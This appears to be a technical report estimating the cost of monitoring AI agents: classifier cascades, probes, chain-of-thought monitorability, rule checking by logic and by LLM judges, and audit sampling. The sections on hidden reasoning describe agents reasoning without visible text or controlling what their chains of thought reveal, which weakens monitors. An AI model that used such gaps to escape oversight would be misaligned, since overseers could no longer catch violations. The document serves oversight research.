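In the oldest system, one classifier read the user's prompt and a smaller one read the response without seeing the prompt. The exchange classifier reads both, so it can evaluate a response in context. It cost 50% more than the oldest system because the larger of the two models had to read the responses too.

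The researchers then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the large one. It read every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, this cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but much of that reduction came from basing the large classifier on a newer model with a more efficient set-up, which alone cut computation threefold.

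The small classifier used 77% of the computation, so reducing the large one's share could no longer save much. The final system therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no computation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the system's computation fell from 0.43 to roughly 0.055, a factor of eight. The final system used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. For the exchanges the probe passes on, the system combines the probe's score with the large classifier's, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

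The probe in this system reads every layer of the model, and Cunningham and colleagues found that reading fewer layers made it less accurate. It still takes little compute. For a model with 46 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, they calculate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a text monitor with 4 billion parameters.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older classifiers' computation, not that of the model they guard. An earlier Anthropic paper put the overhead of its classifiers at about 23% of the model's own computation. If the oldest system in the table had a similar overhead, the final one would add less than 1% to the model's computation.

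The saving doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. In a month of live traffic in December 2025, the final system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Testers paid by Anthropic to look for serious failures found 1 in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. A single failure is too few to show that the rate really fell, but there is no sign that it rose.

In the example, a probe that passes 5.5% of sessions to the text monitor would reduce monitoring from 10% of the agent's computation to about 0.55%. Long sessions could eliminate most of this saving. Suppose a session consists of 100 stretches, each as long as an ordinary exchange, and the probe flags each harmless stretch independently with a probability of 5.5%. It would then flag at least one stretch in more than 99% of sessions. If the text monitor had to read all of those sessions in full, the cascade would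 save almost no computation. The company could send the monitor only the flagged stretches, but the monitor would then lack the context of the rest of the session. An estimate therefore also has to state the share passed to the text monitor, and a figure from short conversations may not apply to agents.

### Does the monitor have to grow with the agent?

So far the text monitor has had 20 billion parameters regardless of which agent it monitors. That is reasonable only if it keeps catching violations as agents improve. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that more capable models make better monitors. It also found that when the monitor cannot see the agent's reasoning, the capability gap between monitor and agent predicts how much the monitor misses.

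Many developers already use large monitors. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one frontier agent monitor another. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, add that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. This doesn't prove that a smaller monitor would fail, since a developer already has its best model available and may care more about catching a rare internal incident than about the cost of computation.

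The choice greatly affects how monitoring compute grows with M. In the example, a monitor as large as the agent would take 2·10<sup>16</sup> operations per session, as many as the agent itself. A cascade would reduce this compute, but the total would still grow linearly with M as long as the monitor's size stayed in proportion to the agent's. If a probe passed on 5.5% of sessions, a monitor of the agent's size would take about 1.1·10<sup>15</sup> operations per session on average, roughly half of what the 20-billion-parameter monitor uses to read every session.

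A small monitor can also make up for some of its weakness by thinking for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that weak monitors watching a stronger agent caught more when they reasoned for longer before giving a verdict. The extra reasoning helped more if the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. In the cost formula, the tokens a monitor writes count the same as the tokens it reads. A monitor that reads 50,000 tokens and then writes 10,000 therefore takes 20% more computation than one that reads the same tokens and gives its verdict at once. Making the monitor ten times larger would add far more computation, though the two changes may not be equally effective.

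In the same study, agents were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought. A developer can therefore replace an agent that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller agent can be as capable and easier to monitor, but the total computation is higher. Suppose the company's new agent had half as many parameters and its sessions were three times as long. M would fall by half, but the agent's computation would rise by 50%. The text monitor's computation, and so the cost of monitoring, would triple because the monitor would have three times as much to read.

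### When the reasoning is no longer on the page

Much of this depends on agents writing down reasoning that a monitor can use. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They conclude that the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring and that it is under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone still provides a baseline, but mainly for tasks in which a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Taylor and colleagues consider methods that read a model's internals promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losing the chain of thought.

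A monitor loses information if the agent can solve hard problems without writing out the steps, or if it can control what its written steps reveal. OpenAI was fairly optimistic about the second problem in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but its researchers were less optimistic by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before any further training can also reason better without writing, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models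 become more intelligent.

Recent models fit that expectation. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers were concerned that OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. AISI later measured the effect with mathematics problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report that includes these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

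*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) seems to show the opposite in smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers altered a step in a model's written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. On problems with four or more steps, which none of the models could solve internally, larger models followed the altered step more consistently. Their answers depended more on what they had written, which is good for monitoring.

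The two sets of results are compatible if the need for written steps depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. A model needs to write out its steps when a problem is too long for it to solve internally. As models improve, they can solve longer problems internally, so writing out the steps becomes optional for more problems. The 14-billion-parameter study found the start of this pattern on two-step problems, where larger models were more often right without writing anything. The authors expect reliance on short chains to fall eventually. An agent might therefore remain easy to monitor on its hardest tasks but become difficult to monitor on easier ones.

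### Size, capability and readability

A new model often has more parameters, greater capability and less readable reasoning than the one it replaces, so it is easy to blame a rise in monitoring cost on the wrong change. Of the three, parameter count has the weakest connection to monitoring cost, since it slightly raises the cost of a probe and has no direct effect on a text monitor. The best evidence on size alone, from models of up to 14 billion parameters, suggests that a larger model can be easier to monitor on hard enough tasks. The much bigger change in GPT-6 Astra can't be attributed to size, because successive models also differ in architecture and training.

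The evidence ties monitoring cost more closely to capability and readable reasoning than to model size. METR's result concerns the capability gap between agent and monitor when the reasoning is hidden. OpenAI found in 2025 that a weak monitor gains more from each additional unit of computation when it can read the agent's reasoning. Together, these results suggest that a company can keep a small monitor for longer before it needs a stronger one if its agent's reasoning stays readable.

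That claim about cost is an inference, since the experiments measured how many violations monitors caught. There is also no reliable way yet to calculate how many parameters a monitor would need for a given rise in an agent's capability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

Less readable reasoning can make monitoring look cheaper. Suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 tokens in each session are written reasoning, and the company's next agent does all that reasoning internally. The text monitor would have only 20,000 tokens to read, so its computation would fall by 60%, but it would probably miss more violations. If the company held only the monitor's size fixed, it would count this as a saving. To compare the two agents fairly, it would also have to hold fixed the share of violations caught, and include any extra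 monitoring needed to restore that share.

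## What does each added rule cost?

The estimates for probes and text monitors used a fixed rule book of 100 rules. The cost of adding another rule depends mostly on whether software can check it without a language model. Engineers can use a formal language to write rules about recorded events, such as which tool the agent called and when, and theorists know how the computation needed to check such rules can grow. Checking a rule about the meaning of a text requires a language model, and only experiments can show how well the model does this.

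### A rule that software can check

Suppose the company tells its agent never to send a file before the user has approved it. Linear temporal logic expresses such rules by combining events with operators about time. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", X means "at the next moment", and p U q means that q eventually happens and p holds until then. The file rule is written ¬send W approve, where W is a weaker "until" that allows for approval never coming. A session obeys the rule if the agent sends nothing before the first approval, or nothing at all if approval never comes.

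Model checking covers every possible run of a program in advance. Ignoring constant factors, Lichtenstein and Pnueli's 1985 algorithm needs about a billion steps for a program with a million states and a formula of ten symbols. Doubling the number of states doubles the work, but adding ten symbols to the formula multiplies it by 1,024. Nobody can list the states of an agent with 200 billion parameters, so this method suits the ordinary software around the agent better than the agent itself.

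A runtime monitor only follows the one run that actually happens. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart showed how to turn a formula into a machine that reads events one at a time and gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or still open. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call this kind of monitoring anticipatory, because each verdict takes account of every way the run could continue. For the file rule, the machine has three states:

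| Current state | Next event: approve | Next event: send | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (still open) | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved (satisfied) | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

If the agent opens a file, edits it, sends it and then receives approval, the machine stays in Waiting for the first two events and moves to Violated at the third. The late approval changes nothing. If the approval had come before the file was sent, the machine would have moved to Approved and stayed there. Each event takes one table lookup, however long the session has been running.

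Building the machine can be much harder than running it. The usual construction first produces a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads infinite sequences and may have several possible next states. Its size can be exponential in the length of the formula. The final monitor has exactly one next state for each event, and *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives its size as doubly exponential. Ignoring constants, the monitor for the file rule, whose formula has four symbols, could have needed 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, states instead of three.

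Some rules need large state machines. If the agent must never close a file exactly ten events after opening one, the monitor has to record which of the last ten events were openings, which takes 1,024 states. Twenty events take over a million. Checking each event still takes constant time, and a programmer can store the twenty yes-or-no facts directly instead of writing out the full state table.

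With 100 rules as short as the file rule, the company can run 100 machines side by side, and each extra rule adds one lookup per event. Merging them into a single machine could take up to 3<sup>100</sup> states, about 5·10<sup>47</sup>. But a merged machine can detect conflicts that separate ones miss. Suppose one rule requires the agent to send a report before it closes the session, and another forbids it to send anything after the client withdraws consent. If the client withdraws consent before the agent sends the report, the agent can still obey either rule on its own, so neither separate machine reaches a verdict. But the agent can no longer obey both rules, which a merged machine would detect immediately.

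Detecting contradictions of this kind takes a lot of computation in general. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing the three-valued verdict requires a PSPACE-complete algorithm. A monitor that uses a simpler definition of the verdicts can run in polynomial time, but it cannot reliably recognise a formula that contradicts itself.

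Simple rules add little delay. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), a filter with 240 rules based on text patterns and similarity to known cases added a median of 15 milliseconds to each request, while a language model that checked the responses added about a second.

Events in a conversation don't come labelled, so something has to decide whether a user who writes "looks fine, I suppose" has given approval. *PL-Guard* (2026) combines a language model's judgements of such facts with a logic program that derives the verdict. It took about 26 seconds per example with either a minimal or a moderately detailed policy. Further detail increased the run time less than proportionally, and the most detailed policy was no more accurate than the second most detailed.

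### Three ways to check 100 written rules

Most of the company's rules will probably stay in ordinary language, and their length affects the monitor's cost. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on written safety policies of different sizes. Between its policies of 16 and 29 rules, the input grows by about 95 tokens per added rule. At 100 tokens per rule, the company's rule book has 10,000 tokens, a fifth of the length of one session.

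The company could put the whole rule book in one prompt, make a separate call for each rule, or retrieve the few rules that seem relevant, say five. Without any reuse of earlier computation, the monitor with 20 billion parameters would have to read:

| Design | Tokens per session | Computation relative to the agent's | Tokens added by one more rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in one prompt | 60,000 | 12% | 100 |
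| One call per rule | 5,010,000 | about 1,000% | 50,100 |
| Five retrieved rules in one prompt | 50,500 | about 10%, plus retrieval | 0, or 100 if retrieved |

When a monitor makes a separate call for each rule, prompt caching avoids most of the repeated processing. A language model's computation for the start of a prompt doesn't depend on what follows, so an operator can store the results and reuse them. If every call begins with the session and ends with the rule, the monitor processes the session once and then 100 tokens for each rule. The total is 60,000 new tokens, the same as for a single prompt containing all the rules.

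Caching may reduce the bill less than it reduces the computation. If a provider charges a tenth of the usual price for stored tokens, 100 calls cost as much as 555,000 new tokens, about nine times as much as the single prompt. The monitor also writes a verdict in each call, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of writing it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods on short texts with about five criteria each. Judging the criteria separately took about five times as many requests, but the cost rose by a much smaller factor.

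If the single prompt starts with the rule book, caching can also let the monitor reuse its work on those 10,000 tokens from one session to the next, which reduces the reading by a sixth.

Retrieval saves few tokens in this example because the session is much longer than the rules. It saves more when a monitor checks each action separately. If the session has 100 steps of 500 tokens, sending the full rule book with each step takes 1,050,000 tokens without caching, and sending five rules takes 100,000. *ShieldAgent* (2025), a system of this type, extracts facts about the action from the agent's output, retrieves the rules connected with those facts and checks the action against them. It also stores successful checking procedures to reuse on similar actions. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a simpler version, which includes only the section of the rule book that applies to the current phase of the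 work.

A monitor can't apply a rule that retrieval missed. Exceptions are especially easy to miss because an exception for emergencies may share no words with the rule it suspends.

### Accuracy and the number of rules

Many experiments on long lists of rules test whether models follow the rules while writing, which is different from checking a finished text. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, a test in which models write a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

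That test is now too easy for newer models. Arize, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI applications, repeated it in May 2026 with a much larger vocabulary. In Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the older models' accuracy begins to fall at 200 to 300 required words, and the newer models' at around 2,000. The newer models differ widely. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000.

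A rule to include a word is unusually simple, and a high average can hide many failures. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, according to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Multiplying the probabilities of following each rule can explain much of this. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva found that failures on different text constraints were almost independent. If a model independently follows each of 100 rules 99% of the time, it follows all of them only 37% of the time.

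The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's false alarms. If each rule leads it to flag 0.1% of harmless sessions by mistake, one more rule can add as many as 1,000 false alarms a day in the example. Handling them could easily cost more than the extra 100 tokens in the prompt.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested how consistently models check conversations against multiple rules. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, to 57 rules. Six models judged 500 conversations, both with the whole set of rules in one prompt and with a separate call for each rule. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, so the two methods should agree. They disagreed on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the model, and on 40–80% with all 57.

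Judges were nearly always more lenient when a single prompt contained all the rules. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the conversation against only the rule about regulated advice, but none when it checked against the whole set. The single prompt also made judges more lenient on some of the rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy.

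These are rates of disagreement, and the separate calls could be the ones that are wrong. If each call mistakenly flagged 2% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, 57 calls would together flag 68% of them. Disagreement also rises with the number of rules partly because a different verdict on one rule can change the result for the whole set. Even so, the company can't assume that putting all its rules in one prompt would give the same verdicts for less money.

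Liao and colleagues trained one judge to match its own separate verdicts, which reduced disagreement from 71% to 38%. Its average reasoning grew from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, a small addition to a 50,000-token session. Telling the judges to go through the rules one by one was less reliable, reducing disagreement for three models but increasing it for two.

Rules that software can check are better left to software. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model counted 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did.

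### Exceptions and conflicts

The 101st rule adds 100 tokens to the prompt, and it could conflict with any of the 100 rules already there. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs and 200 rules form 19,900, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the possible conflicts between pairs. An exception to an exception can involve three rules at once, and 100 rules form 161,700 triples.

*SafePyramid* shows how much these connections between rules matter. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The simplest has about 16 rules that a monitor can apply one by one. The second has about 29, including exceptions that suspend other rules and conditions that tighten them. The hardest has about 33 rules of the same kinds, expressed in terms of an invented framework. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases under the simplest policy, 35.3% under the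 second and 12.9% under the hardest. The corresponding figures for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an OpenAI model made for applying written policies, were 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

The 29-rule policies are both longer and more complicated, so these scores alone can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity. In another test, the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affected it. Its score on the 29-rule policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, close to the 46.5% it achieved on the simplest policies under the same method. Once the related rules had been identified for it, the model had little further difficulty with the exceptions. GPT-5.5 also gained much more from extra reasoning on the policies with interacting rules than on the simplest ones. Interactions can therefore raise the monitor's cost by making it write more, even if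 the policy hardly gets longer.

OpenAI also found that a model had difficulty applying several policies together. In its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave the correct label for every policy in a prompt in 46.3% of cases. The test didn't vary the length of the policies, so it doesn't show how length alone affects accuracy.

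The evidence is mixed on whether instructions interfere with one another. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) name tension and conflict between instructions as an important reason models do worse as the number of instructions rises to ten. But Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, which suggests that conflict plays little part. The choice of instructions may explain the difference, since rules about behaviour conflict more often than constraints on wording and format do.

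In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines, searched for conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs, about 3% of those possible, from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, plus two variants from users who clearly favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

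Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 (the answer strongly opposes it) to 6 (the answer strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

Disagreement between models helped researchers find faults in the written rules. They used three judge models to check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In such cases, the researchers found principles that directly contradicted each other. They had designed the scenarios to force conflicts, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary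 use.

The judges had trouble with the text too. Any two agreed about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of their disagreements came from reading the same principle differently.

At the same rate of about 2.7 scenarios per pair, the company could test all 4,950 pairs of its rules with about 13,500 scenarios, just over 1% of a day's sessions. Computation is therefore a minor part of the cost, and the larger part is deciding what the agent should do when rules really conflict. If one pair in twenty conflicted, someone would have to make about 250 such decisions.

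Writing those decisions into the rule book can make the monitor more consistent. Liao and colleagues had a language model revise their 57 rules, and the two best versions added explicit priorities and exemptions. These versions removed disagreement between the two ways of judging in 17.8% and 21.4% of the test conversations and introduced it in 4.0%.

### A lower bound on reaching agreement

Nayebi's theoretical paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* treats a large number of objectives as unavoidably increasing the communication required for agreement. In it, N agents, human or artificial, have to agree on J objectives (J is used here because M already stands for model size). Each objective gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on each objective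 differ by at most ε. For some objectives and beliefs, every method needs at least on the order of J·N<sup>2</sup>·log(1/ε) bits.

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum number of bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For 100 objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 2,700 bits, up to a constant factor, which is roughly the size of one written rule.

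The bound rises to a much larger J·N<sup>2</sup>·(Dν + log(1/ε)) for a narrower class of methods, in which each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first establish shared beliefs in a particular way. Here D is the number of possible states, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If every possible session is a state, D is enormous. Nayebi also gives a procedure for agents with unlimited computing power that always succeeds, using on the order of J·N<sup>2</sup>·D + J<sup>3</sup>·N<sup>7</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>) messages at most, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

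These assumptions only partly fit a monitor that reads a rule book. The company can give one person the final say on what the rules mean, so only that person and the monitor have to agree, and N is 2. Most of the information travels one way, in the 10,000 tokens of the rule book. The bound contains D for some methods, but this monitor needn't use them. The lower bounds are all for worst cases, and a language model trained on human writing probably starts with a fair idea of what most rules mean. The person and the monitor need to agree only once per rule book, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of sessions.

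In other respects, the company's problem is harder than the formula implies. As the three judges of the Model Spec showed, handing over the text doesn't settle what it means, so the company still has to send examples and corrections. The lower bound also treats objectives as separate and adds up their contributions. If every pair of rules needed its own agreed priority, J would be 5,050 instead of 100, and the minimum would grow with the square of the number of rules.

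### The cost of changing a rule

Revising a formal rule means building a new machine, which takes almost no work for something like the file rule. Changing a rule in ordinary language is also quick if the monitor reads the rule book with each session. A traditional classifier learns a policy only from thousands of examples that developers have labeled according to it, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents this difference as a main reason to use a model that reads the policy itself.

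That flexibility requires computation in every session. OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total compute to such reasoning in some launches, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. The best choice depends partly on how often the rules change. Suppose the company used a probe trained on 20,000 sessions, and people took ten minutes to label each one. Relabelling them all would take about 3,300 hours, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts. The company could reduce this by relabelling only the sessions the new rule affects.

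A monitor may also fail to apply a change to its written rules. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that a conversation had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply written policies, switched in only 36%. The company would have to test each revision before relying on it. Because the surrounding rules affect how a judge applies a rule, the test should cover the other 99 rules as well.

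A new rule may also require checking old sessions, for instance if a regulator asks whether the agent has already broken it. Checking 30 days of logs against one rule means reading 30 million sessions, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, which is as much as the monitor reads in 25 days of normal work with all the rules in one prompt. If the rule concerns only sessions in which the agent sent a file, and those are 2% of the total, software can select them and cut the reading to half a day's worth.

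The company can also try a rule on past cases before adopting it. *Agent Gym* runs each proposed rule on a sample of past cases and adds conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts, if the rule catches cases it shouldn't. After adding a rule, the company needs a new sample to estimate how often the agent breaks the rules, because reviewers judged the old sample by the old rules.

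## When is a sample enough, however large the volume?

A company can learn how often its agent breaks the rules by reading a random sample of sessions. The sample can support a conclusion about all the sessions, and it often doesn't need to grow when the volume does. Financial auditors use samples because they can't inspect every invoice of a large firm, and their terms fit AI agents well.

*ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the audit-sampling standard of Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines the population as the entire set of data about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. For the company, this could be the million sessions from one day. The auditor sets a confidence level and a tolerable rate, which is the highest share of violations they will accept. At 95% confidence, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one violation if violations are as common as the tolerable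 rate.

### Discovery sampling

When violations should almost never happen, auditors can use discovery sampling. They check randomly chosen items and stop to investigate at the first violation. If they check a planned number of items and find none, they conclude that the violation rate is below the tolerable rate.

The planned number follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share p of all sessions contain a violation. A randomly chosen session is clean with probability 1 − p, and s of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>. For 95% confidence, this probability has to fall to 5%:

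(1 − p)<sup>s</sup> = 0.05, so s = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the sample size is about 3/p.

V doesn't appear in the formula. If 1% of sessions contain a violation, each draw has a 1% chance of hitting one, whether the company has a million sessions or a billion. The formula only requires that the sample be a small part of the population. In the example, where a review takes ten minutes, the work is:

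| Tolerable rate | Sessions to check | Eight-hour reviewer shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 624 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 6,241 |

The first row matches accounting practice. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, publishes a guide called *Audit Sampling* (2025). A table that the firm Patron Accounting credits to this guide also gives 59 items for a tolerable rate of 5% when the auditor expects no violations.

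Raising the confidence level adds much less work than lowering the tolerable rate. Bodkin and colleagues apply the formula to audits that test whether an AI developer's staff understand their own research. If 5% of contributions would fail such an audit, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding a failure and 90 audits have a 99% chance. Doubling the number of audits makes a miss ten times less likely, while cutting the tolerable rate tenfold takes ten times as many audits.

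Doctors use the calculation in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that after n operations without a certain complication, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only risks above 3%.

### A fixed rate or a fixed number?

If the tolerable rate is fixed, the number of violations the company tolerates grows with V. At 1 in 100,000, it tolerates ten a day now and would tolerate 1,000 if customers started 100 million sessions a day. It might prefer to keep the number at ten.

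Suppose K sessions contain a violation and the auditor checks a random share f of all sessions. The auditor misses each violation with probability 1 − f, and misses all K with a probability of about (1 − f)<sup>K</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/K</sup>. For a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, the auditor has to check 95% of the sessions if one contains a violation, 26% if ten do, and 3% if a hundred do.

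This formula also leaves out V, but f is a share, so the number of checks is f times V. If K is fixed, that number grows in proportion to V. If K grows with V at a fixed rate p, so that K = pV, then f shrinks to about 3/K. V cancels out, and the number of checks is again about 3/p.

| What the company holds fixed | Checks for 1 million sessions | Checks for 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate: 1 violation per 100,000 sessions | 259,000 | 299,000 |
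| Number: 10 violations | 259,000 | 26 million |

At a million sessions a day, both policies require about 5,400 reviewer shifts, roughly a quarter of the number needed to read everything. At such a low rate, sampling doesn't save much until the volume is larger. At 100 million sessions a day, the fixed-rate policy requires about 6,200 shifts and the fixed-number policy about 540,000.

IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), from Ireland's audit regulator, describes the effect of population size on sample size as "negligible" for large populations. It makes an exception for monetary unit sampling, in which the auditor draws individual euros from an account instead of whole invoices. With that method, a larger account needs a larger sample if the tolerable error stays at the same sum of money, but not if the tolerable error grows in proportion to the account.

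A rate suits minor violations, such as a wrong opening time, that the company can pay to correct from each session's revenue. A fixed number makes more sense if each violation destroys a customer's records, because the hundredth loss is as bad as the first. For harms so serious that even one is too many, K is 1 and sampling saves almost nothing.

### Election audits and the margin of victory

A risk-limiting audit compares a reported election result with the paper ballots. Officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Colorado completed its latest audit of an autumn election in November 2025, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election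 Audit Complete* (2025).

The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends far more on the margin than on the number cast. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California at a 10% risk limit. Voters there cast 13.7 million ballots, and he won 61.1% of the vote. The expected sample is 120 ballots for a winner with 60%, 480 for one with 55% and 3,860 for one with 52%.

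These figures come from ballot polling, which uses the sampled ballots alone. In a comparison audit, auditors also check each sampled ballot against the voting system's record of it. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) reports that halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample in a polling audit but only doubles it in a comparison audit.

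The margin in these formulas is a share of all ballots, so it works like a tolerable rate. If the margin is instead fixed as a number of votes, the required sample again grows with volume. Lindeman and Stark's rule for comparison audits requires checking 4.8/m ballots at a 10% risk limit if the records contain no errors, where m is the margin as a share. Confirming a lead of 10,000 votes therefore takes 48 ballots when 100,000 people voted and 4,800 when ten million did.

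Drawing a random ballot also requires a list of how many ballots each box holds, which officials call a manifest. They normally compile it by counting the ballots in every box, so this work grows with the number of ballots. In the model used by Fuller and colleagues, the manifest takes 95–99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose estimating the boxes' contents, for example by weight, and using a further sample to test the tabulator's more precise counts. For California at a 3% margin, this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster.

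Software can list a company's sessions at very little cost, but a session missing from the log cannot be sampled. The FRC therefore expects auditors to seek evidence that the population is complete.

For some rules, the required sample grows with V, even at a fixed rate. One method that Fuller and colleagues propose includes a check that no two ballots carry the same identifier. A sample reveals a duplicate only if it contains both copies, so for a given share of duplicates, the required sample grows with the square root of the number of ballots. The same applies to the earlier rule that no two sessions may promise the same appointment. With a hundred times as many sessions, the company would need a sample ten times as large.

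### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Ballot polling can use a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each observation. Lindeman and Stark base theirs on a method by the statistician Abraham Wald. If the reported winner has 60% of the vote, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.18 for every ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for every ballot for someone else. The auditor stops when the score passes 9.9. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would bring it to 10.15. If the score falls below 0.011, officials count all the ballots.

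If the race were a tie, the two kinds of ballot would be equally likely and the score would stay the same on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten. The auditor can therefore check the score after every ballot. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

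Discovery sampling fails many good AI agents, a weakness that a sequential test can correct. If the tolerable rate is 1 violation in 1,000 sessions and an agent's true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,995 sessions still has a 26% chance of containing a violation. That violation wouldn't show that the true rate is too high. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about positive tests for animal disease.

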